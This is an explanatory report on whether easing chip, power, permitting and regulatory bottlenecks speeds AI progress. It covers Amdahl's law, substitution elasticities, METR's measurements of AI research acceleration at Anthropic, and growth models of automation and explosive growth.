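# Does removing constraints speed up AI progress? The evidence on technical, regulatory and political bottlenecks

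## What a bottleneck is and how to tell whether removing one helps

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a long production chain. Manufacturers make specialised chips, developers install them in data centres that can draw as much power as a city, laboratories use them to train models, and companies sell access to the models. At any step, something can run short or someone can withhold permission. Companies and governments often single out one obstacle (scarce chips, slow building permits, the queue for a grid connection, export controls, product rules) and claim that AI would advance faster without it. They are sometimes right, depending on what else is scarce at the time and what they mean by "advance".

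A bottleneck is an input or step whose scarcity limits the output of the whole process. A binding constraint is the limit that holds output down now, so only easing that limit raises output immediately. The stricter term is useful because an input can be scarce, expensive and constantly complained about without being what currently limits output.

### Capability, capacity and deployment

"Faster AI" can refer to any of three outcomes. Capability progress is improvement in what the best AI systems can do. Capacity built is the computing capacity that firms have installed and can run. The industry measures it in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, and a large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1 GW. Deployment is the use of AI systems by people and organisations outside the laboratory that made them.

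A rule can slow one of these without slowing the others. A licensing requirement for medical software may keep a diagnostic model out of hospitals without affecting the training run that produced it. A county's moratorium (a temporary halt on new permits) stops construction there, but if the developer has another site ready, the next model still arrives on time. A laboratory that pauses training for safety reasons delays capability gains, while its customers keep using the existing model.

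Over several years, the outcomes affect each other. Revenue from deployment pays for data centres, which supply the compute (the processing work done by chips) for new models. But these links are slow and weak, so a study that finds an effect on one outcome doesn't by itself show an effect on another.

### Chains, shares and substitutes

Suppose a country has chips for 10 GW of data centres, power for 8 GW and permitted sites for 12 GW. A data centre needs all three inputs, so firms build 8 GW.

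| Change | Chips (GW) | Power (GW) | Sites (GW) | Built (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| More permits | 10 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| More chips | 14 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| More power | 10 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| More power and more chips | 14 | 14 | 12 | 12 |

Adding only permits or only chips has no effect. Raising power from 8 GW to 14 GW adds only 2 GW, because chips then limit the total to 10 GW and the other 4 GW of power goes unused. Adding both power and chips raises the total by 4 GW, at which point permits become the limit. So a study can correctly find that faster permitting has no benefit this year and still be a poor guide to its effect two years from now.

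Similarly, when several waits run in parallel, shortening one speeds up the project only if it is the longest. Suppose a permit takes 12 months, chips take 18, and grid interconnection (the study and approval a large power user needs before it can draw from the grid) takes 36. If the developer starts all three on the same day, the site opens in month 36, and halving the permit time changes nothing. But if the utility won't begin its study until the developer holds a permit, the site opens in month 48, and halving the permit time lets it open six months sooner.

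For steps that follow one another there is a standard formula, Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share *p* of a job runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a ten-hour job and make half of it run ten times faster. Five hours shrink to thirty minutes, the other five hours stay as they were, and the job takes 5.5 hours, so the whole runs 1.82 times faster. Even if the quick half took no time at all, five hours would remain, and the job would never run more than twice as fast. Meanwhile the untouched half has gone from 50% of the working time to 91% of it, which is why people who have just sped something up tend to find themselves complaining about something else.

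METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Employees who used the company's strongest internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the company's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures are consistent under Amdahl's law if the twelvefold gain applied to just over half of the work. This is only a rough calculation. The figures have different baselines, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the employees' answers to informal polls as very weak evidence.

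The next constraint is hard to spot, even from inside. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. But Infobae notes that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and that METR has no confidence in that conclusion.

People often find a way around a shortage, but the chain and Amdahl's law both assume that they don't. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by one per cent and output stays the same. If σ is zero, firms use the inputs in fixed proportions, as in the chain. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output however much there is of the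 other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and an abundance of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

Grid electricity and electricity from on-site gas turbines are close substitutes, since a chip runs equally well on either, while electricity and chips are close to pure complements. A developer that cannot replace grid power this month may have its own turbines in two years, so a constraint that is severe at first may loosen without any change in policy. Much of the theory of bottlenecks depends on whether AI production contains a weak link, a task so essential that abundance elsewhere cannot make up for its scarcity.

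### Measuring capability

Capability has no natural unit, unlike capacity, which is measured in gigawatts, or deployment, which researchers can count in users, firms or rides. The broadest measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI, which produces the index, uses at least four benchmark scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, and that old scores can move by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

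Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In its early September 2026 table, Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model, led with 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). The newer models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top.

That interval spans 6.4 points, more than five months of progress at the recent pace, which makes the effect of a policy hard to detect. A reform that made capability progress 10% faster would add 1.4 points in a year, too little to detect in a few models' scores. The pace also changes for reasons unrelated to policy. Epoch AI puts it at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A government that had relaxed a rule that spring could have mistakenly credited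 its reform with nearly doubling the speed of AI progress.

The other common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable since May 2026. An update that November added far longer tasks, but 16 hours is the last limit METR stated for the older set of tasks.

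Time-horizon estimates become very rough near the top of the range that the tasks can measure. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results put only a loose upper bound on its ability. The estimates also depend on how they are calculated. When METR (2026) fixed one modelling mistake in March, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

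Both measures rest mostly on tasks that a computer can mark, but ordinary work includes many that it can't. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own index.

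Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, on real tasks inside AI companies, models reach 80% success only on work that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times greater, respectively. Some of the gap comes from how task length is defined, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Naam's OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Still, the gap is large enough that a rise in ECI should not count as evidence of a matching rise in useful work.

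### What a causal claim needs

A claim that removing a constraint sped something up compares what happened with what would have happened had the constraint stayed. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it.

The clearest test is to assign people at random to work with or without the constraint. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same piece of model-training code run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the assignment was random, the Opus group's results are a fair estimate of how the Fable group would have done with the older model. The evidence is narrow, though, because the study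 was a pilot with one well-defined task.

Governments do not assign grid connections or export bans at random, so researchers look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event such as a sudden ban affects one group but not a similar one. If they can't find one, they compare the periods before and after a change, and the result then depends heavily on whether the earlier period was normal.

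METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is decent evidence that the pace of progress at Anthropic changed, but much weaker evidence of why. It estimates that Anthropic's own capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a great deal of uncertainty. It also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so that a return to normal would look like a speed-up. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the frontier after lagging behind it. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear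 to explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Comparing places can also mislead when the constraint is physical, because a blocked project may move elsewhere. Suppose two similar counties are each about to get a 1 GW data centre. One bans data centres, and its developer builds next door instead, so the first county has nothing and the second has 2 GW. A researcher who compares them will report that the ban reduced capacity by 2 GW, when the county lost 1 GW and the country lost none. Similarly, a state that loosens its rules may attract projects that would otherwise have been built across the border, which makes the change look more effective than it was. The local loss matters to a mayor, but a claim about the speed of AI should be based on the change in total capacity.

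Researchers also need to distinguish delayed projects from cancelled ones, which can look the same at first. A 1 GW data centre that opens 18 months late loses 1.5 gigawatt-years of computing, while one that never opens loses a gigawatt-year for every year it would have run. If all frontier AI development stopped for three months and then resumed at its old pace, capability would stay about 3.5 ECI points below where it would otherwise have been. Some of that gap might close if laboratories used the pause to plan better experiments. Researchers have to check again months or years later to tell these cases apart.

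The evidence on AI meets these demands unevenly. The logic comes from growth theory, and estimates from AI research and studies of firms test how much of the speedup in research and coding carries through to results. Supply forecasts and audits of data-centre projects cover capacity. Researchers can study actual rule changes in chip export controls, bans and data rules in Europe, and the licensing of driverless cars and medical AI. Case reports cover the political disputes and safety pauses of 2026.

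## Theories of technological bottlenecks, from lagging components to weak links

Growth economists and historians of technology tend to form different expectations about bottlenecks. The historians mostly describe shortages that people noticed, worked on and eliminated. In the economists' models, a few slow tasks can hold back a whole economy for decades, however much everything else improves.

### Lagging parts and the effort they attract

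Nathan Rosenberg, an American economic historian, asked in a 1969 article why inventors work on one problem rather than another. He thought prices alone couldn't explain this, because firms welcome savings on any cost, so he looked at imbalances within production. Around 1900, new steel alloys allowed cutting tools to run several times faster, but existing lathes were too weak for the strain, so manufacturers redesigned them with heavier frames and more power. In eighteenth-century England, the flying shuttle sped up weaving until spinners couldn't supply enough yarn. Inventors then mechanised spinning, yarn became plentiful, and weaving was the slow stage again until the power loom.

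A sudden loss of supply can have the same effect. In 1942 Japanese conquests cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber, and by the end of the war American factories were making synthetic rubber on a huge scale. A shortage can therefore speed up work on a substitute. This makes it harder to judge what would have happened without the shortage, because fewer people would have worked on the substitute.

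Thomas Hughes's history of electric power, *Networks of Power* (1983), calls the lagging part of a system a "reverse salient", a military term for a stretch of the front that has fallen behind the advance on either side. Thomas Edison's first power stations supplied direct current at low voltage, which needed so much copper that a station could serve customers only within a mile or so. Edison devised wiring that used much less copper, but the distance problem remained. Engineers working on alternating current solved it with transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again for use. The solution to a reverse salient may therefore be a rival system that makes the old one obsolete.

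On this view, a bottleneck attracts the effort that removes it. If that is right, lifting a constraint by policy saves only the time engineers would have taken to get round it, so the benefit is smaller than the constraint's current effect suggests.

That time can be very long. Heavy, weak batteries were the obvious reverse salient of the electric car in 1900. Edison spent about a decade working on them, but petrol cars still took over the market. Batteries good enough for a mass-market electric car arrived roughly a century later. Histories of successful technologies contain few such cases, so they make bottlenecks look easier to remove than they are.

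### From O-rings to weak links

The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In his model, a product is worth something only if every step goes well, so the success rates of the steps multiply. If a product takes ten steps and each goes right 99% of the time, about 90% of the products work. If one step falls to 50%, only 46% work, and perfecting the other nine steps raises that to just 50%.

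Repairing the bad step adds 45 percentage points. But if the other nine steps each went right only 80% of the time, the same repair would add less than 7. Removing a bottleneck helps most where everything else already works well, which is one reason the same reform can succeed in one country and do nothing in another.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a paper first circulated in 2017. They treat the economy as a set of tasks, and AI as the latest stage in a long process of moving tasks from people to machines. If machines took over the production of ideas as well as goods, growth could in principle accelerate without limit. In practice, the sectors that are hard to improve keep growth within bounds, according to the summary of this result in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026).

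Growth can "run away" in two technical senses, which Trammell and Korinek distinguish in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. The growth rate can keep rising without limit, or it can rise so fast that output becomes infinite on a finite date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so such a date is best read as the point where the model stops applying.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), is the fullest attempt to quantify weak links. They warned in their draft of 29 March 2026 that the numbers might change, and some since have, so the logic is easier to judge than the numbers.

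### What infinite productivity is worth

Suppose AI did some tasks infinitely well and left the rest as they are. Jones and Tonetti write total output *Y* as a combination of the output of each task, *Yᵢ*, with a weight *αᵢ* for its importance:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so each term in the sum gets smaller as its task becomes more abundant. The size of each term therefore measures how much its task holds output back.

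In a competitive market, a task's share of total costs equals its share of that sum. Call the cost share of the tasks that AI takes over *s*. Once their output is infinite, their terms fall to zero, and the sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old value. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the factor by which output grows:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies the formula to software, which accounts for about 2% of US output, and to cognitive work. Labour receives about two thirds of output, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work a machine could do at a computer. The last column shows a more extreme case, in which the tasks that are not automated account for only 5% of costs.

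| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | Almost everything (s = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.005 | × 1.11 | × 2.1 |
| 0.3 | × 1.009 | × 1.19 | × 3.6 |
| 0.5 | × 1.02 | × 1.5 | × 20 |
| 0.75 | × 1.06 | × 3.4 | × 8,000 |

At σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − *s*), which is Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast part, and infinitely good software raises output by only 2%. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, doing all cognitive work at no cost raises output by 19% (the draft prints 18%). At 0.75, the same change more than triples output.

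These are one-off gains in the level of output, and the formula omits a lot. It assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, they would double the labour for that work, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% in the same model. Retraining half the workforce would take years, so the gain may be closer to 19% at first and 48% later. The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti considered a version in which people invent new kinds of goods, and report that it complicates the model but leaves many of its predictions unchanged.

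The evidence on σ comes from estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that finds an average of 0.3, and recent studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits because they also reflect changes in which tasks firms automate, while σ measures only substitution between tasks.

They also point to the share of US business income that goes to computer equipment. It fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became abundant. The falling share is decent evidence that σ was below 1 for the computers of the past, but weaker evidence about a technology that may be able to do a much wider range of tasks.

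### Automation since 1950

A company replaces a clerk with a machine once the machine becomes cheaper. The two cost about the same at that point, so in Jones and Tonetti's model the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and clerks mostly don't, so an analyst who measured the effect too early would conclude that automation had failed.

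To see how much this mattered historically, they imagine that US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines keep improving at their historical pace, but only at the roughly one-third of tasks they already did. As these tasks become cheap, they make up a shrinking share of costs, so further improvement in them matters less. Total factor productivity growth, the growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain, averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. In the imagined history, at least 87% of that growth disappears. On this account, most growth came from automating new tasks rather than from improving machines at tasks they already did.

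The weak point is how Jones and Tonetti measured automation. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list about a hundred or more essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction of each task machines performed in each decade. They considered having research assistants search the literature instead, but judged it too big a job. The printed instructions for the car industry still include a line about considering the fraction of farms that have automated a task, apparently left over from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to get error margins.

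In their own checks, if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the measured gap between the improvement rates of machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the draft gives no figure for lost growth in that case. The lost share also depends on σ, rising from 57% if σ is 0.1 to 134% if σ is 0.5. The higher figure would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The 87% is therefore best taken as an illustration of the mechanism. It is plausible on other grounds that automation mattered a great deal, but the 87% figure adds little support until someone measures automation better.

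### Two futures and how fragile they are

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the model forward in time. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve the machines, which take over more tasks. They run the simulation under two assumptions. In the first, the pattern of American business as a whole continues. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their improvement outpaced people's by 9.5 percentage points a year.

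If AI continues the broad pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual US rate, so it is better treated as an upper bound than as a forecast for particular years.

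Whether growth explodes in this model depends on a quantity called Φ, which measures how strongly each round of ideas feeds the next. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth of output

If people improve by 0.5% a year, the automation rate is 1.7%, σ is 0.3 and output growth is 3%, the approximation gives a Φ just under 1. The full model gives 0.95 for business as a whole and 2.06 for the computer industry. Changing σ to 0.5 in the approximation raises Φ to 1.3, so even the cautious scenario ends in an explosion, while changing it to 0.1 lowers Φ to 0.8. Economists can't currently measure σ well enough to tell whether Φ for the economy is above or below 1.

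The model's prediction that change will be slow is more robust than its prediction of how large the change will eventually be. With the computer-industry numbers, a simplified version that leaves out the details of individual tasks reaches an explosion after about 22 years, while the full model takes about 40. This rough comparison suggests that weak links nearly double the wait even when the feedback is very strong.

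The paper is less than a year old, but its estimates have already changed a lot. Jones and Tonetti put the productivity gap between machines and people at 5 points or more in their January draft, using a slightly different definition, and at 3 or more in March. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave in February, automation explains around half of past growth and an explosion arrives after a 75-year delay. By May, the fast scenario in Jones's slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), reached 13% growth instead of just under 10%, while the scenario in which AI continues past patterns barely changed.

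### The case for a faster break

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in 2026, expects at least 30% growth by 2040. The disagreement is mostly about when machines will do the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people at any such task that growth requires by about 2030, with general-purpose robots doing the physical part. By then σ would hardly matter for human labour, because other limits, such as energy, would have replaced labour as the weak link.

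The argument holds if the robots arrive. But it extends a trend measured mostly on computer tasks to manual work such as wiring, and the blogger offers little evidence for that step beyond early demonstrations of robot dexterity. Jones and Tonetti's data, by contrast, end between 2017 and 2023, so they would barely show a recent break in the trend.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues, in line with Rosenberg, that firms have strong reasons to aim research at bottlenecks, since whoever owns the scarce input earns the most from it. In Jones and Tonetti's model they can't do this, because all research adds to a single stock of ideas, which improves every task according to a fixed pattern. If research does go where the bottlenecks are, they should give way faster than the model predicts.

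The early evidence on where AI directs research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues report a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. One worry is that AI draws researchers to questions with plenty of data, which may not be the ones holding a field back. In protein research, however, AI eased a real bottleneck, the lack of known structures. After the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, work increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures, much as the historians would expect.

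Incentives can also become the weak link. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI helps firms combine distant ideas, but it helps their competitors too, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time before something better replaces it. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms can switch to small, safe improvements. This result is theoretical and holds under particular conditions, but it shows how research could speed up without producing more breakthroughs.

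*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the case for slow growth. It models research as sectors that help one another. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. It then adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Both loops are opposed by the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, so that each advance takes more effort than the last. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh this tendency.

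In their simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

The two models disagree less about bottlenecks than their figures of six and forty years imply. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces an explosion once machines have taken over the last weak links. The models differ mainly in how early full automation comes and whether AI research can advance faster than everything else. Davidson and colleagues' simulation assumes that AI fully automates software research and calculates the consequences. If the last few per cent of that research need scarce human judgement, or more computing power than anyone has (a question for the estimates of AI research), the six-year figure no longer follows.

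Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a companion essay without the mathematics, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, and the software loop's are the lowest even though it needs no new factories.

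Both camps also face the objection that more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do those parts at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, whether the number goes from ten to twenty or from a billion to two billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for the enormous numbers of AI researchers that automation would create. According to the paper, automated research would probably still produce a technological explosion, but later.

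### Rules and institutions as the weak link

Some tasks stay with people because machines can't do them, and others because the law forbids automating them, but in growth theory the effect is much the same. In one of Jones and Tonetti's variants, 3% of tasks always need human labour, for whatever reason. If AI follows past patterns, this makes no visible difference to growth for about 75 years, because so many other tasks still need people. But if the economy behaves like the computer industry, the same 3% prevents explosive growth altogether. Legal weak links therefore have little effect on growth while many other tasks are slow, but they hold it back a great deal once almost all the others have sped up.

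Unlike physical limits, laws can be changed, ignored or avoided by moving elsewhere. They also vary in how much work they reserve for people. A rule that a doctor must sign every scan report leaves little work if the doctor signs without reading, and a lot if she has to reach her own opinion first.

Hughes compared the electricity systems of Berlin, Chicago and London in the early twentieth century. Engineers in all three cities had access to much the same technology, but British law and local politics left London with dozens of small electricity companies running at incompatible voltages and frequencies, while Chicago had one large, efficient network. London's reverse salient was political, so better generators could not remove it.

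Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu leave open how far this applies to AI in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews the arguments for and against growth about ten times faster than today's. They find most objections unlikely to be decisive. They consider explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but think high confidence in it is unwarranted. The remaining uncertainties include the strength of the regulatory response, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation.

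Besiroglu debated the subject that year with the innovation economist Matt Clancy in the magazine *Asterisk*. Clancy, the sceptic, stressed that invention depends on slow steps, such as physical experiments and winning people over to a new product, and that a few of these could hold back the rest. Besiroglu gave more weight to the size of the reward. If AI labour could multiply a country's output, governments would find it hard to keep restrictions in place while a rival abandoned them. Past technologies are a poor guide to whether this incentive would overcome the obstacles, because none offered a reward that large. Countries have held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops for decades, but in doing so they gave up far less than explosive growth.

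Some writers think that regulation of AI's use matters little. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a 2025 talk by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, opens with a passage from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation could easily slow the adoption of AI in medicine or law. But he argues that it is enough for AI to automate AI research, and that the automated researchers will then solve the remaining bottlenecks themselves.

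This works better for technical bottlenecks than for legal ones. A million automated researchers might design a cheaper robot, but they can't grant themselves a medical licence. They could produce better evidence of safety, or a product so useful that voters demand it, but they would still have to wait for voters and officials to act.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a transformative but normal technology, as opposed to a superintelligent one. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from their spread through society. They expect that spread to be slow, because people, organisations and institutions can adapt only so fast, and slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. The classic precedent is the electric motor, which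 brought little gain to factory owners who simply put one in place of the steam engine. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

A "normal" technology can still have very large effects. Jones also thinks that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that a jump in capability produces a matching jump in use. Higher benchmark scores can't settle this, because they measure capability, not use. A rapid rise in unsupervised use of AI for high-stakes work would count against their claim.

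Jones gives one reason why institutions might become stricter as AI improves. Weak links delay the benefits, because nearly every link has to improve before output grows rapidly. But in the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that they may also make harm come sooner, because an attacker has to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack a bank or a virology laboratory long before it makes the average person much richer. A government that saw the damage first would have grounds to add constraints while the economic case for removing them was still weak.

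Aschenbrenner's claim is about capability progress and Narayanan and Kapoor's is mostly about deployment, so both could be right for a time. That period depends partly on how long investors will fund research before deployment pays for it. In Davidson and colleagues' economic loop, higher output pays for further research, so slow deployment would weaken the loop once investors stopped making up the shortfall.

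## Estimates of whether AI research can speed up without more compute

Some of the fastest forecasts of AI progress depend on ending the shortage of researchers. If AI systems could do the work of the people who build them, a laboratory could add the equivalent of thousands of staff within months. Chips and data centres take much longer to build, so at first these AI researchers would have to share the computing power the laboratory already had. In the extreme case, called a software-only intelligence explosion, AI would improve its own algorithms at an accelerating pace on a fixed stock of chips.

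Theory rarely predicts which change to a model will help, so AI researchers train models to find out, and every training run takes compute. The dispute is over how far more or better thinking can replace those runs.

### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

Call the labour that goes into research *L* and the compute that goes into it *C*. If the two count equally, the usual formula for total research effort *F* is

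F = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This formula has the same form as the one for the whole economy in the theory of weak links, but here σ measures how easily labour replaces compute. When *L* and *C* are both 1, *F* is 1. Suppose *L* then rises to 10 while *C* stays at 1. If σ is 2, ρ is ½ and *F* becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.16)², or 4.3. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and *F* becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. As σ approaches 0, *F* approaches the smaller of the two inputs, which is still 1, so the extra researchers add nothing.

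| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, though that ceiling may be too high to matter for a long time. The result also depends on the weights. If compute made up two thirds of research effort instead of half, ten times the labour at σ = 1 would multiply effort by only 2.2. *F* measures effort rather than discoveries, so if ideas get harder to find, a laboratory whose effort has hit its ceiling will make slower and slower progress.

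### What laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate σ for frontier AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company should buy more compute per employee, and the size of that response gives σ.

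The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two are strong substitutes. In that case, large numbers of automated researchers could speed up progress a great deal using the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful for research whatever the size of the best models. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so laboratories may need experiments close to the size of their largest training runs. When Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of such experiments it could support, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers are nearly useless without extra experiments.

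The result reverses because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, wages fell as a share of laboratories' research spending. If the other input is compute, the companies were replacing people with something that was getting cheaper. If it is frontier experiments, they were paying increasing amounts for something they apparently couldn't replace with people.

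The data can't settle which description is right. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. According to a later estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, and a wrong ratio wouldn't distort the results if it stayed constant. But the ratio is so uncertain for even one company in one year that it is hard to trust that it held steady for a decade.

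The baseline estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if compute prices are calculated differently. At 0.89, the inputs are complements, although with equal weights the ceiling on research speed would still be more than 300 times today's pace. The frontier estimate stays near or below 0 in nearly every check, but every check assumes the same one-third ratio.

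In their model, if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, research effort levels off, and an explosion can happen only if each discovery makes the next one proportionally easier. A constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### How strong the feedback loop is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the earlier σ estimates inconclusive and tries to measure the feedback more directly. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as laboratories need less training compute to reach a given level of performance. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has since fallen about 700-fold.

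The quantity to estimate is a feedback elasticity, the percentage by which the flow of new improvements would increase if algorithms were 1% more efficient. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, each round of improvement yields proportionally less than the last, and the acceleration fades.

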